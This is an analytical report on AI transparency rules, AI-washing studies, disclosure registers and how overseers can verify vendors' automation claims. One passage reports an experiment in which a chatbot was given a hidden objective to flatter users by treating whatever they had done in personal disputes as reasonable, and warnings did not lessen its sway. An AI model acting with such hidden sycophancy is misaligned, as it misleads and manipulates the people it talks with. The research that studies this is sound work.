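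These documents are vague partly because the statute requires only "a high-level summary" (Public.Law, *Civil Code section 3111*). PYMNTS's *AI Developers Avoid Details in Initial Training Data Disclosures Under California Statute* (2026) observed that the first documents from OpenAI and Anthropic followed that phrase closely and left out details of particular datasets. According to the law firm Goodwin (2026), other developers had been waiting to see what those two would publish and will probably imitate them. *AI Transparency Data Disclosures* (2025), from the law firm Weil, had already offered a questionnaire and template for drafting the statements. Boilerplate spread in securities filings through this kind of copying.

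Model Republic's blog post *Why is Anthropic’s training data disclosure AI-generated?* adds that the title of Anthropic's PDF still contained the word "DRAFT", and that a detection tool classified the text as entirely AI-written. Workado's case is a reason to be cautious about such tools, and an AI-written document can still be accurate. The word "DRAFT" in the title is better evidence that Anthropic did not take great care over the document.

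The EU's summary is a form with set questions, some of which require specific answers. One is about a model's dependencies. OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) states that OpenAI did not make this model by modifying or fine-tuning an earlier one. A startup that had adapted someone else's model could not truthfully give that answer, so buyers can learn something from it about whose technology is in the product. But the same entry states that the information on training data also covers all later releases of the model, so customers won't learn from a new summary whether an update involved new kinds of data.

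The answer on dependencies is almost identical in OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-5.5* (2026) and OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-5.2* (2026). The repetition is harmless, since the same answer can be true of three models. Both summaries are first versions, last updated on July 29 and 30, 2026, days before the European Commission gained the power to fine developers. OpenAI may have had other reasons for the timing, but it suggests that enforcement at least gets companies to fill in the form.

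Even a complete summary may not serve the people it is supposed to help. Shen and colleagues call this a "specification gap", meaning that a law requires information suited to a different aim from its own. An author who wants to know whether a developer used her novel learns little from being told that the data include copyrighted books. She needs to be able to submit the title and get a yes or no. She also cannot settle the question by asking the chatbot for passages, because a model may have been trained on a book without ever reproducing it.

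### The Foundation Model Transparency Index

The Foundation Model Transparency Index, published by researchers at Stanford, Princeton and other universities, measures how much the makers of large general-purpose models disclose, whether or not a law requires it. The latest edition, *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), scored 13 companies on 100 indicators, with one point for each indicator satisfied. The indicators cover what goes into a model (data, labour and computing power), the model itself, and how people use it. Many require specific details, such as the five main sources for each way a company acquires data.

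The average score was about 41. IBM scored 95, the highest in the index's history, while xAI and Midjourney scored 14. Seven of the best-known developers, including Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and Meta, averaged 36. Companies disclosed least about training data, computing power, and the use and effects of their models after release. Most published test results, but none adequately disclosed how much its training data overlapped with the tests, so outsiders could not tell how much a good result depended on the model having been trained on the questions.

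In Stanford CRFM's *Anthropic Transparency Report*, one of the assessments behind the scores, Anthropic missed a point because it had not identified the specific sources of data for Claude 4, the model under assessment. It had, however, described its web crawler's conduct in some detail, including that it avoids password-protected pages.

The average score appears to have fallen sharply in 2025, after rising from 37 in 2023 to 58 in 2024. Part of the fall comes from changes in the index. The researchers rewrote the indicators that year and added companies such as Alibaba, DeepSeek and xAI. They also had to gather the information themselves for six companies, and companies that prepare their own reports tend to score considerably higher. Stanford's AI institute, HAI, mentions the new criteria when it reports the lower average.

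Some of the decline is real, though. AI21 Labs disclosed the computing power and energy used to train its model in 2024 but not in 2025, which no change in scoring can explain. The scores of companies in both editions also changed by very different amounts. Amazon lost 2 points, Anthropic 5, Google 6, OpenAI 14, Meta 29 and Mistral 37. Tougher indicators alone would probably have produced more similar losses.

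The index scores companies on how much they disclose, not on whether it is true. A high score is evidence that a company has answered specific questions, which is what matters here, but not that its models are good or its answers honest.

### Why the disclosures are vague

Some of the missing facts are too complicated to describe briefly, which may be one reason companies leave them out. Nobody can list trillions of tokens on a web page, and a company can't disclose when its model will fail if it doesn't know. But many of the missing facts are short. In 2025, 98 of the British reports named Microsoft as an AI supplier, while 65 indicated that the company relied on an outside AI provider but didn't name it. IBM's score also shows that a developer can answer most of the index's detailed questions, although IBM may have less to lose than a company whose whole business is a leading chatbot.

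Weak enforcement explains missing or late documents better than it explains vague ones. Presto replaced its claims with figures only after it learned of the SEC's investigation, and OpenAI's European summaries for GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.5 are dated the week before fines became possible. But if a broad description already satisfies California's law, a larger fine would not make OpenAI's summary there more specific unless the state first required more detail.

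The wording of the rules therefore better explains how specific the disclosures are. OpenAI gave California a list of broad categories and gave the EU a plain answer about whether it had built GPT-6 Astra from an earlier model. Both disclosures described the same kind of product, and the main difference was the question. However, OpenAI had nothing embarrassing to report about its model's origins, which weakens the comparison. A developer that had quietly adapted a competitor's model would have more reason to be evasive.

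Cybersecurity disclosures in the United States support the same view. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues report that companies wrote more about cyber risks after the SEC issued guidance, but researchers still disagree about whether the disclosures improved. In 2023 the SEC adopted more specific rules.

Jaworski and Sutton suggest that companies may also choose to be vague because specific statements about risk could bring lawsuits or alarm investors. Their figures fit this explanation well. British companies were about three times as likely to be specific about how they used AI as about its risks, although both subjects appeared in the same annual reports. Risks are harder to describe because they haven't happened yet, which may explain part of the difference. It probably doesn't explain why companies said almost nothing about harm that had already occurred, although many may have had none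 to report.

Customers can give developers a reason to disclose more without any new law. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* reports that the four developers selling mainly to businesses earned about five times as many points on data, labour and computing power as the other nine. Their customers presumably ask harder questions and can switch to another supplier. This gives some support to the view that existing law is enough when the buyer is a bank, but less when the buyer is a shopkeeper paying $49 a month.

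Companies' systems for managing AI risk may also be too new to give them much to report. If so, disclosures should improve as those systems mature, but among British companies that mention AI risk, the share making specific disclosures has not risen since 2023. For financial years beginning in 2026 or later, boards that follow the UK's Corporate Governance Code have to declare whether their main internal controls worked. These declarations will be a better test because they will give companies that have controls on their AI an occasion to describe them.

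## Whether investors and buyers judge better when told the mechanism

A specific disclosure is useful only if it helps people judge better, trusting good systems more and bad ones less. Most experiments on AI labels measure only whether people's opinion of a product rises or falls when they learn that it uses AI. That doesn't show whether they judge better, because a label that lowered trust in every product equally would not help anyone choose between them.

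### What a false AI label does

Some computer mice sold as "AI-assisted" merely have a button that opens a chatbot. In *AI Washing Inflates Expected Performance but Not Interaction Outcomes*, von Felten, Müller and Schöning (2026) tested how such a label affects users. They asked 28 students to click on targets with an office mouse under three conditions. In one, the students knew that the mouse was ordinary. In another, the researchers told them that predictive AI was correcting jerky movements. In the third, the AI supposedly also used their heart rate and perspiration, which a sensor under the left hand appeared to measure. In fact, the mouse and its settings never changed, and the sensor measured nothing.

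Before each round, the students rated how well they expected to do compared with the other versions, from 1 (worse) to 7 (better). They gave the ordinary mouse an average of 3.61, the "predictive" mouse 5.57 and the "biosensor" mouse 5.64, so the more elaborate story raised expectations about as much as the simple one.

The researchers measured actual performance with Fitts' law, a 1954 model of pointing. A target's difficulty in bits is log₂(2D/W), where D is the distance to the target and W is its width. The time needed to hit a target rises linearly with its difficulty. A target 1 cm wide and 8 cm away has a difficulty of log₂(16), or 4 bits. The lines fitted to the students' clicks predict that hitting it would take 0.78 seconds with the ordinary mouse, 0.77 with the "predictive" one and 0.76 with the "biosensor" one. Throughput, which combines speed and accuracy, was 5.54, 5.57 and 5.60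 bits per second, differences small enough to be due to chance. Error rates stayed between 8% and 9%.

The students' ratings of workload and usability after each round didn't improve either, so using the mouse seems to have partly corrected their false expectation. But in interviews many described the "predictive" mouse as smoother or faster, and none suspected a deception, even when asked. A customer who tries a product may rate it fairly and still believe a false claim about how it works.

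The students were young and mostly from technical subjects, and the sample was too small to detect anything less than a medium-sized effect on performance. The study had no version with real AI, and no student learned the truth before using the mouse. It is good evidence that a false label misleads people before they buy, but it didn't test whether a true description would have helped them.

### How people react to learning that a company used AI

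In *AI-washing*, 401 American adults read about a fictional health insurer that covered less of their costs than they had expected. The insurer had claimed either that it used AI or that it didn't. Participants then learned whether it had really used AI to calculate their coverage, and rated their attitude to it from 1 to 7. Their average ratings were:

| | Used AI | Did not use AI |
|---|---|---|
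| Claimed to use AI | 2.49 | 2.44 |
| Claimed not to use AI | 2.12 | 3.39 |

The researchers, Greg Nyilasy and Harsha Gangadharbatla, compared each dishonest insurer with an honest one that had made the same claim. The insurer that hid its AI scored 1.27 points lower than the one that truthfully denied using any, a large effect of 0.97 standard deviations (a measure of how widely people's ratings varied). The insurer that falsely claimed to use AI scored only 0.05 points lower than the one that really used it. People's willingness to renew their policies followed a similar pattern. The researchers concluded that consumers punish companies for hiding AI but not for overstating it.

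This comparison mixes dislike of lying with dislike of AI. The insurer that hid its AI had both lied and used AI, while its honest counterpart had done neither. The insurer that falsely claimed to use AI had lied, while its honest counterpart had used AI. Averaged over the whole table, lying lowered an insurer's score by 0.66 points and using AI lowered it by 0.61. The two penalties therefore add up in the first pair and almost cancel out in the second.

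The conclusion reverses if we compare insurers that did the same thing. Falsely claiming to use AI lowered the score of insurers that didn't use it by 0.95 points, while falsely denying it lowered the score of those that did by only 0.37. The result held when the researchers controlled for people's general attitudes to AI, but someone can like AI and still not want it to calculate their health coverage. The study therefore doesn't show that customers forgive AI washing, least of all when AI is what they are paying for. It also can't show whether customers would notice AI washing, since every participant learned the truth.

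Disclosing AI use can lower trust even when nobody has lied. Oliver Schilke and Martin Reimann of the University of Arizona ran 13 experiments with more than 5,000 people, and trust fell in all of them (Ober, 2025, *Disclosing AI use can backfire, research shows*). Students trusted a professor 16% less after learning that the professor used AI for grading. Investors trusted a firm 18% less when its advertisements disclosed AI use, and clients trusted graphic designers 20% less. Trust fell even among people who often used AI themselves and when the disclosure added that a person had reviewed the output. It fell further when someone else exposed the AI use.

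People seem to have been reacting largely to the label, since trust fell by similar amounts for quite different kinds of work and an assurance of human review didn't prevent it. The loss of trust would reflect good judgement if the AI had made the grading or the designs worse and people had correctly inferred that. To show better judgement, an experiment would have to vary the quality of the work and find that trust falls only for professors whose AI grades badly.

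The label's effect also depends on the setting. It raised students' expectations of a mouse, but *AI labeling reduces the perceived accuracy of online content* (2025) found that AI labels made online content seem less accurate. The paper also cites earlier research in which people rated identical material differently depending on whether the label named AI or a human as the author.

The loss of trust gives honest companies a reason to keep quiet. If disclosure is voluntary, a firm that admits to using AI might lose a fifth of its clients' trust, while a silent competitor loses nothing unless someone exposes it. Requiring both to disclose would remove this disadvantage, but it might also discourage companies from using AI that works well.

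### Warnings about how a system behaves

A more informative label changes people's opinion of a system but may not protect them from it. Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues (2026, *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence*) had 2,610 people discuss a real personal dispute with a chatbot. The researchers had given the chatbot a hidden objective, which was to treat whatever the user had done as reasonable. One group saw no label, and a second saw only "This chatbot is AI, not human". A third saw a warning that the chatbot might agree with them even when they were wrong, and a fourth saw the same warning with a sentence about the harm this can do to relationships and well-being.

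The plain AI label, which is roughly what Article 50 of the EU's AI Act requires, had no detectable effect on anything the researchers measured. The two warnings lowered people's trust in the chatbot, their view of its objectivity and their willingness to use it again by 0.11 to 0.18 standard deviations. But people who saw the warnings remained about as convinced that they had been right in the dispute and were no more willing to apologise or make amends.

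The warnings may have slightly reduced these beliefs. The best estimates are reductions of 0.08 and 0.09 standard deviations, with a margin of error that runs from a slight increase to a reduction of about 0.20. All participants used the same flattering chatbot, so the experiment couldn't show whether a warning would help people pick a better one. Warned participants were less willing to return to the chatbot, which suggests that it might. Ibrahim and colleagues also say a warning might give users a false sense of understanding the system, which other research has linked to greater reliance on AI advice.

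### Choosing between good and bad systems

A better experiment would let buyers choose among systems of known quality. Different groups would see a description of each system's mechanism, a test result, both, or neither. It would support the disclosure position if buyers who saw both chose better than those who saw only the test result, and the testing position if the descriptions added nothing. Researchers would also have to count harms that an accuracy test doesn't measure, such as a leak of confidential bills.

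Erlei, Cau and colleagues (2026), in *When Life Gives You AI*, came closest to testing this with a simulated market. They asked 330 people to make 30 decisions each about whether a patch of skin looked cancerous, whether to approve a loan, and whether a hotel review was genuine. For each decision, participants could decide themselves or delegate to one of ten simulated AI systems. Good systems were right 90% of the time and bad ones 15%. Depending on the group, three, six or nine of the ten systems were bad. A correct answer earned 30 coins, worth about ten cents.

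Some participants saw no information about the systems, and others saw an accuracy rating for each. The rating was imperfect because a third of the bad systems did well in tests but failed in use, having been trained on poor data. Workado's text detector had a similar flaw, since it scored well only on academic text. Another group of 30 people saw ratings of both accuracy and data quality, and nine out of ten of the systems they faced were bad.

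The accuracy rating helped as long as bad systems weren't too common. Compared with participants who had no information, those who saw the rating earned extra coins equivalent to about 1.2 more correct answers in every ten when three systems were bad, and 0.8 more when six were. When nine were bad, the gain was too small to distinguish from chance. In that market, three of the four systems with a high accuracy rating were bad, so someone who picked one of the four at random would be right only about 34% of the time (0.25 × 90% + 0.75 × 15%). Participants who also saw the data ratings could identify the one good system, and they got about three more answers right in every ten than those with no information.

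This supports requiring disclosure, because a fact about training data helped people whom test scores alone would have misled. But the conditions were unusually favourable, since the ratings were simple and always true, and every system with good data was a good system. A seller's own vague summary of its data doesn't give buyers such a rating, so someone independent would have to judge the data and produce one. A better test could also have exposed the bad systems without any information about their data, since they were wrong 85% of the time in use.

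Even people with full information delegated only 57.7% of their decisions, although they could always identify a system that was right 90% of the time. This cost them an average of 147 coins, or about five correct answers out of 30. Accuracy ratings alone likewise changed which systems people chose but not how often they delegated. Erlei and colleagues suggest that people may delegate too little because they are overconfident, want to stay in control, or still distrust AI. If so, better disclosure can help people choose a system but may not help them decide how far to rely on it.

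Experience was a poor substitute for the ratings. Participants who saw no information learned after every decision whether the answer was right, yet their estimates of how many systems were bad hardly improved. But they faced ten new systems each round, so they couldn't stay with a good one as a real customer can. *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI* (2026) cites controlled studies in which the accuracy people saw for themselves often influenced their trust more than stated accuracy did. That favours free trials over published scores, although the same research suggests first impressions can persist.

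Explaining how a system reaches its answers may help people less than rating it. According to an experiment that Erlei and colleagues cite, people struggle to judge the quality of an algorithm's predictions both before and after using it, and explanations can make this harder.

### What share prices show

The evidence on investors comes from share prices rather than experiments. Wen and Guo's study of Chinese companies, which compares talk about AI with later investment, also tracks share returns. Companies that talked about AI one standard deviation more gained about 1.26% relative to the market in the days around an earnings announcement, but this advantage largely disappeared over 180 days. Among companies the study flags as AI washing, the same amount of extra talk went with a return about 7 percentage points lower. Companies with higher investment scores did better over the 180 days,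 by almost 5 percentage points per standard deviation.

A rise in the share price followed by a fall suggests that markets correct slowly. Investors hear a company's talk about AI at once, but they learn that it has little substance only as later accounts, patent records and analysts' reports come out. If most investors could tell at the time of the announcement that the talk was empty, they would have had no reason to bid up the price. Those who do suspect it may find it too risky or expensive to bet against the shares, so the price stays high for a while.

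The 7-point figure is less reliable than the general pattern. Wen and Guo flag a company partly by its investment over the year after the announcement, a period that overlaps with the 180 days. Suppose a manufacturer sincerely plans to use AI, then loses its largest customer. If it lays off research staff and its shares fall, Wen and Guo would count it as AI washing that the market had punished. The length of the initial gain is also uncertain, because the paper's introduction gives it as three to six months, while the reported results cover only a few days.

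American shares show a similar but much smaller effect. Li (2025), whose paper is also called *AI Washing*, studied 721 listed companies outside the technology sector from 2016 to mid-2024. Li compared what managers said about AI in earnings calls with the share of employees whose CVs described AI-related jobs. One standard deviation more talk about AI went with a gain of about 0.25% over three days, but a loss of about 1.2% over the following 360 days if the company had no AI staff in the next four quarters.

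Li's 2026 conference poster puts the eventual loss at 1.9%. It also reports that one standard deviation more AI staff preceded a gain of 9.3% over 12 months, down from about 25% in the 2025 draft. Li changed the measures between the two versions, and an estimate that changes this much is better evidence of the effect's direction than of its size. The poster also reports that companies about to sell new shares talked much more about AI without hiring more AI staff, and that the market rewarded this talk about seven times as much as at other times. Investors may therefore be easiest to mislead when companies are about to sell them new shares.

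*Speculation in the Age of AI*, a 2025 conference paper, finds a slower correction. Companies whose talk about AI exceeded their efforts were overvalued for three quarters, and the effect reversed over the next seven. The reversals were larger where institutions owned a smaller portion of the shares and where outsiders knew less about the company. This somewhat supports the case for disclosure, since it suggests that prices are less accurate when information is scarce.

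Professional investors seem better able to manage without a new law. Li found that companies that talked more about AI were held by a larger number of AI-focused funds, unless they lacked the AI staff to match. Wen and Guo found that long-term institutions held less of the companies flagged as AI washing, while short-term traders bought more. They credit the institutions' visits to companies, but report no results that test this. A fund can visit an office or buy data on employees' CVs, but someone investing $2,000 of savings can't, and may buy at an inflated price.

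None of these studies compares investors who were given a description of a company's AI with investors who weren't. The consultancy Keystone cites a September 2025 paper in which companies' first substantive AI disclosures in their annual reports preceded unusually high returns. So investors respond to substantive disclosures, but they also respond to empty talk. A rising price doesn't show that they judged correctly.

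A new rule requiring companies to report how much of their "automated" work people do could provide better evidence if it applied to some companies before others. If the share prices of companies that exaggerated corrected sooner where the rule applied, that would support the disclosure position. If prices corrected only when measured results such as error rates came out, that would support the testing position.

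### Business buyers

Businesses can demand documents and product trials, but many victims in the FTC's recent AI cases were businesses. Asking questions did not protect Cox Media Group's customers, because its staff had false answers ready. A legally required disclosure could be just as false, but a buyer could at least compare it with what the salesperson said.

Professional readers seem to need short documents as much as anyone else. *Impact Assessment Card* (2025) tested two ways of presenting an AI system's risks and benefits, a card and a report, on 65 AI developers, 65 compliance experts and 105 members of the public. On average, all three groups did their tasks faster and better with the card. One compliance expert said that it "conveyed the gist of the AI system". The result is encouraging for anyone designing a disclosure form, but the study compared two formats and didn't test disclosure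 against no disclosure. It also doesn't show what a procurement team reads when it is close to a deadline and has already seen a good sales demonstration.

Experts don't always use the information well either. In one study that Erlei and colleagues cite, radiologists made better decisions with an AI assistant when its prediction was certain, but didn't adjust their judgement properly when it was uncertain. In another, doctors performing endoscopies weighed an AI's advice rationally. A statement of a system's limitations could therefore help some professionals without changing what others decide.

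A disclosure is useful to a large buyer to the extent that it reveals what the buyer's own trial can't, such as which company's staff will see its bills. A roofer with three employees probably can't run such a trial and, much like the participants in the simulated market, has to choose using whatever ratings someone else has provided.

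## Whether overseers can use and check what is disclosed

If a roofer has to rely on ratings, someone has to examine the systems and produce those ratings. Overseers are better placed to do this than customers because they have time to read documents and can hire specialists. Regulators can often demand records that a seller would refuse to show a customer. Overseers also see many systems, so they can compare one company's figures with another's. If nine invoice services report that software handles 65% to 75% of their invoices and a tenth reports 95%, an inspector has reason to visit the tenth first.

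Disclosure to overseers can still fail if the documents leave out important facts, if the duty to file doesn't cover important systems, or if nobody checks the documents against what the systems do. Requiring a longer form might make the documents more informative, but it wouldn't help overseers find companies that never file.

### New York City's hiring law

In *Null Compliance* (2024), Wright, Muenster, Vecchione and colleagues had 155 students check whether 391 employers had posted the bias audits and notices to candidates that New York City's Local Law 144 requires. The students found audit reports from 18 employers (under 5%) and notices from 13.

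The other 373 employers did not necessarily break the law. Some may not have used automated hiring tools. Others may have decided that the law didn't cover theirs, since employers judge for themselves whether a tool influences hiring decisions enough to be covered. Wright and colleagues call the result "null compliance" because an outsider can't tell whether an employer that published nothing broke the law. The employers' discretion may also have skewed the published audits. Nearly all of them reported impact ratios above 0.8, the level below which American regulators often suspect discrimination. An employer whose tool scored 0.6 could have dropped the tool, or decided that the law didn't apply and published nothing.

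City officials had more power than the students but didn't use it well. The state comptroller audited their enforcement in December 2025 and called it "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). The city's consumer protection department had found one violation among 32 companies. RiskTemplate's *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026) reports that state auditors reviewed those companies and found 17 potential violations the department had missed. Two competent reviews should not differ by that much, although the 17 can't be read as a violation rate because one company may account for several of them.

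In a statement that 100 Percent Bronx (2025) reposted, the comptroller's office said the department had particular trouble when employers "did not disclose AI use or post bias audits". Officials who search disclosures for violators will miss employers that disclose nothing. The department could instead have asked sellers of hiring software for lists of their customers in the city.

The audits had weaknesses too. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) notes that the city's rules let the auditor decide how to get access to the algorithm, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it. The rules also allow an audit to exclude some historical data, such as a particular period, as long as it discloses this. In *What we learned while automating bias detection in AI hiring systems*, Galdon Clavell and González Sendino (2025) analysed audits conducted under the law and raised concerns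 about the metrics and the reliability of the data. They work for a firm that makes auditing software, so they have a commercial interest. But the law failed mainly in its coverage and checking, since better audits would not have told anyone about the 373 employers that posted none.

### Public summaries of AI medical devices

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) reviews evidence about a medical device before the maker can sell it, and then publishes a summary. The health news site STAT examined the public documents for 161 AI products that the agency approved between 2012 and 2020. According to *Artificial Intelligence, Heuristic Biases, and the Optimization of Health Outcomes*, the documents for only 73 products disclosed how much patient data the maker had used for validation. Of those, 13 gave a breakdown by gender and seven by race. A hospital that wanted to know if a product had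 worked on patients like its own could therefore find the racial makeup of the validation data for about 4% of the products.

*Generalizability of FDA-Approved AI-Enabled Medical Devices for Clinical Use* covered all 903 AI devices on the FDA's list up to August 2024. The documents reported a clinical performance study for 505 devices and stated that there had been none for 218. A hospital committee can use the second kind of statement to refuse an untested device. For the remaining 180, about a fifth, a reader apparently couldn't tell whether a study had been done. Only 145 of the 505 evaluations gave data by sex.

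Public information is also limited in Europe. *A trustworthy AI reality-check* scored 14 radiology products, all in a medium-to-high risk class, on how much information about them was public. The median score was 29%. For most products, the maker disclosed nothing about how it had collected the training data or which patients the data came from, and four products had no published validation results.

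Asking developers directly seems to work better. *Piloting a Survey-Based Assessment of Transparency and Trustworthiness* asked the developers of three medical AI tools specific questions, giving one point for a full answer and half a point for a partial one. Two tools scored 67% and the third 59%. Three cooperative developers are too few for a proper comparison, but the scores suggest that much of the missing information exists and that overseers could get it by asking specific questions. The developers blamed most of the remaining gaps on business constraints and on knowing too little about data they had obtained from others.

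In the United States, the main problem is therefore the content of disclosures. FDA reviewers see a fuller file than the public does, so the shortage of information mostly affects other overseers, such as hospital purchasing committees. Europe also has a coverage problem. Only makers of implantable devices and devices in the highest risk class must publish a summary in the EU's device database, according to *The AI cycle of health inequity and digital ageism*. The database records whether a device is software but not whether it uses AI, so overseers can't use it to list AI devices. The FDA's list of AI devices has made follow-up possible. *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* searched another FDA database for reports of problems with the listed devices after they went on sale.

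### Model cards in American hospitals

ONC, the federal health technology office, proposed to abolish the 31 source attributes for predictive tools, writing that there was no public evidence that "a single doctor, nurse, or administrator" had accessed, recorded or modified even one. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, quoted this claim in a letter opposing the proposal (California Department of Justice, 2026) and said it contradicted what his office had learned from hospitals.

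Neither side had good evidence about whether people used the disclosures. ONC cited a lack of published evidence, but there would be none if nobody had studied the question, and the requirement had been in force for less than a year when ONC made its proposal. Hospital software can usually record who opens which screen, so ONC could have asked developers how often users opened the disclosures.

California's evidence shows that hospitals needed the information, but not that they used it once they had it. Bonta's office began questioning hospitals in August 2022, more than two years before the requirement took effect. Many replied that they relied on the vendor's assessment that a tool was ethical and unbiased, and that vendors kept important details secret. The California Department of Justice also cites a survey by the Coalition for Health AI, whose members include hospitals and technology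 companies, in which about 90% of more than 150 respondents rated transparency as important. However, people can value transparency without reading what is disclosed.

Counting how often clinicians open the attributes would be the wrong test anyway. Under ONC's *Decision support interventions* (2025), certified software had to let "a limited set of identified users" switch predictive tools on. A nurse doesn't usually choose which sepsis alert the hospital runs. Nonalgorithmic reports that some commenters on ONC's proposal argued that the real readers were governance, procurement and safety teams. Such a team might read the attributes only once, before a purchase that affects thousands of patients, so the access counts would be very low.

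Hospitals also have a legal reason to read these disclosures. Section 1557 of the Affordable Care Act requires hospitals to make reasonable efforts to find out which of their decision tools use variables such as race, sex or age. That duty will remain after ONC's requirement ends.

This disclosure was unusually specific, and it had wide coverage because nearly all hospitals use certified software. But nobody appears to have measured how often the disclosed attributes were accurate, or whether committees chose differently after reading them.

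### Public registers of government algorithms

British public bodies have been able to publish a standard record of each algorithmic tool they use since 2022, and the government announced in February 2024 that central departments would have to do so. The register had only 59 records at the time of the Open Government Partnership's *United Kingdom digital governance story*, partly because departments had to search through large amounts of information to find their own tools. OECD's *UK Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard* later counted 125, and Tesseract Academy's *Algorithmic transparency corpus* has 136 from 73 public bodies.

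Some of these records could be useful to the people affected. Data in Government's *Making the Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard (ATRS) mandatory across government* (2025) describes one for a tool that rates garages on how likely they are to break the rules on vehicle safety tests. A garage owner can learn from the record that an algorithm helps decide whom inspectors visit. Another record, on the supercomputer behind the national weather forecast, probably addresses a concern few people had.

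It is hard to tell how complete the register is. According to the OECD page, departments met a target of publishing records for all the in-scope tools they had identified as of March 2025. But the departments identified the tools themselves, and the target left out their associated public bodies. The UK government's *Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard guidance for public sector bodies* also lets departments withhold information that could harm law enforcement or someone's commercial interests, or help people game the system. These exceptions are sensible but are likely to leave gaps where an outsider would most want to look, such as policing and software bought from private companies.

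New York City's list of algorithmic tools also depends on agencies reporting their own, the state comptroller's auditors found in August 2026 (City & State New York, 2026). A city spokesman replied that the latest annual list had a record number of tools, but that could mean either that agencies are reporting better or that they are using more algorithms. An earlier audit of four state agencies found that New York State had no inventory and that there was confusion about whether existing tools counted as AI (*State audit warns of major gaps in oversight as AI spreads*, 2025). Australia requires federal agencies to publish statements about their use of AI, but researchers found that many were not reporting properly (Region, 2026).

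An auditor could estimate how many algorithmic tools a register leaves out by compiling a second list from a different source, such as payments to software suppliers. If the second list has 50 tools and 30 of them are in the register, the register probably contains about 60% of all tools. If the register has 136 records, the true total would then be about 136 / 0.6, or 227. The estimate assumes that tools found through payments are as likely to be registered as any others. Tools that staff built themselves won't appear in the payments, so the auditor would need another way to find those.

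Much less is known about whether anyone acts on the records. The Government Digital Service's *Working in the open* describes an evaluation in March 2026 that analysed published records to judge how well they raised public understanding and trust. Analysing the records can't reveal who read them, and more trust is not an improvement if the tool works badly. A count of the tools that departments changed or dropped after an outsider read the record would be more informative, but none seems to exist. The registers' clearest failure is that they are incomplete, and this persists because few people check them against other sources.

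### How to check each layer

An overseer can check part of every layer cheaply, but a determined liar can defeat most of the cheap checks.

| What to check | Cheap checks | Checks that need inspection powers |
|---|---|---|
| Human work | Response times; contractor hours reported by the seller | Processing logs, payroll, the contractor's own records |
| Ownership | Supplier contracts that the seller agrees to show | Payment records that could reveal a hidden supplier |
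| Technique | Trial invoices with unusual layouts | The model and its code |
| Data | Public sources, such as the thesis behind Workado's detector | Training files and records of their origin |
| Objective | Comparing the advice with what would cost the customer least | Commission agreements and engineers' targets |
| Performance | New invoices sent through an ordinary customer account | Error records for all customers |

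Companies pay for human work, so it leaves financial records. If an invoice service handles 100,000 invoices a month and people type 5% of them at three minutes each, the typing takes 250 hours. If people type 30%, it takes 1,500 hours. A difference that large would show up in the bill from the contractor who supplies the typists. A company that rents its model also pays for each request it sends, so a month with 100,000 invoices but only 70,000 requests would suggest that the other 30,000 invoices never reached the software. The gap could also have an innocent explanation, such as several invoices being sent in one request, which the processing logs could confirm.

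Overseers can also use logs to see how much people change a system's output. Medicare, the American public health insurance programme for older people, is testing AI in six states to help decide whether to approve certain treatments in advance. In Texas, the AI approved 62% of requests, and 84% were approved after human review, according to figures relayed by Nonalgorithmic. Reviewers therefore approved at least 22 of every 38 requests that the AI had not, or 58%. The AI was not necessarily wrong about these requests, since it may approve only clear cases and pass the rest to people. But a vendor would be exaggerating if it claimed that its AI made the decisions.

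The Medicare agency checked its vendors and sent compliance demands to four of the six in the first three months. It did not tell the public, and the records came out because the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, sued for them. Inspection powers therefore help patients and hospitals only if the inspector acts on the findings or publishes them.

Of the things a company might disclose, its technique is the most expensive to inspect and often the least useful, because inspectors can rarely tell when a large neural network will fail by looking inside it. If the company rents its model, it can't hand the model over, so the regulator would also need power over the developer. Access to the model still helps regulators confirm that customers are using the same one that passed a test. Under Article 74 of the EU's AI Act, authorities can demand a high-risk system's training data,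 but they can demand its source code only when other evidence has proved insufficient.

Performance takes much less work to check. A regulator could collect 1,000 new invoices and have two people each spend two minutes per invoice establishing the right answers, which would take about 67 hours in total. If the regulator then submitted the invoices through an ordinary customer account, the company couldn't assign extra typists for the test.

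### Checking a claim of 95% automation

Suppose the invoice company tells a city's procurement office that its service is "95% automated". In a typical month it handles 10,000 invoices, and software reads 7,000 of them without human help. Most people would call that 70% automation, but the company could arrive at the 95% figure in several ways.

The automation rate might be a share of fields rather than invoices. Each invoice has ten fields, so the month's 10,000 invoices contain 100,000 fields. If staff entered only 5,000 doubtful fields on the 3,000 invoices that needed staff, software read 95% of the fields. The procurement office should ask what counts as an intervention, and whether a person who approves a value without changing it has intervened.

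The company might instead count corrections by customers but not by its contractor's staff, much as Presto left workers abroad out of its "non-intervention" rate. If customers corrected 500 invoices, the rate would again be 95%. The office should therefore ask the company to count every intervention, before or after delivery, no matter who employs the person who makes it.

The company could also exclude difficult cases. If it classes 2,600 handwritten or blurred invoices as "unsupported", 7,400 remain, of which software read 7,000, or about 95%. The office needs the total number of invoices customers uploaded, including any the company excluded.

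The period a figure covers also matters. Suppose customers upload 100 invoices on each of 20 ordinary days and 4,000 on each of the last two days of the month. Software might handle 95% on the ordinary days but only 64% on the last two, when people send in their worst scans. A figure from an ordinary week would be accurate but would leave out the days when the typists fall behind.

A better question would be, "Of all the invoices customers uploaded between July and September, on how many did any person enter, change or approve a value?" The office could then choose 200 of those invoices at random and ask for their processing logs. About ten logs should show human work if people handled 5% of the invoices, and about 60 if they handled 30%. The contractor's bills would help the office tell whether the company had altered the logs.

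The office should also ask for the error rate at the same level of automation. The company could reach 100% automation by letting the software guess at every doubtful invoice, but the city would make more wrong payments.

### False filings as evidence

Some disclosures may be worth having even if nobody reads them at first. A company that files a false statement creates a dated record of its claim, which an overseer can use later if a former employee complains or a system fails. Nonalgorithmic makes a similar point about the hospital attributes, which gave a hospital something to compare with the tool's actual performance. If the law also requires a named executive to sign the statement, the company will find it harder to argue that nobody was responsible for checking it.

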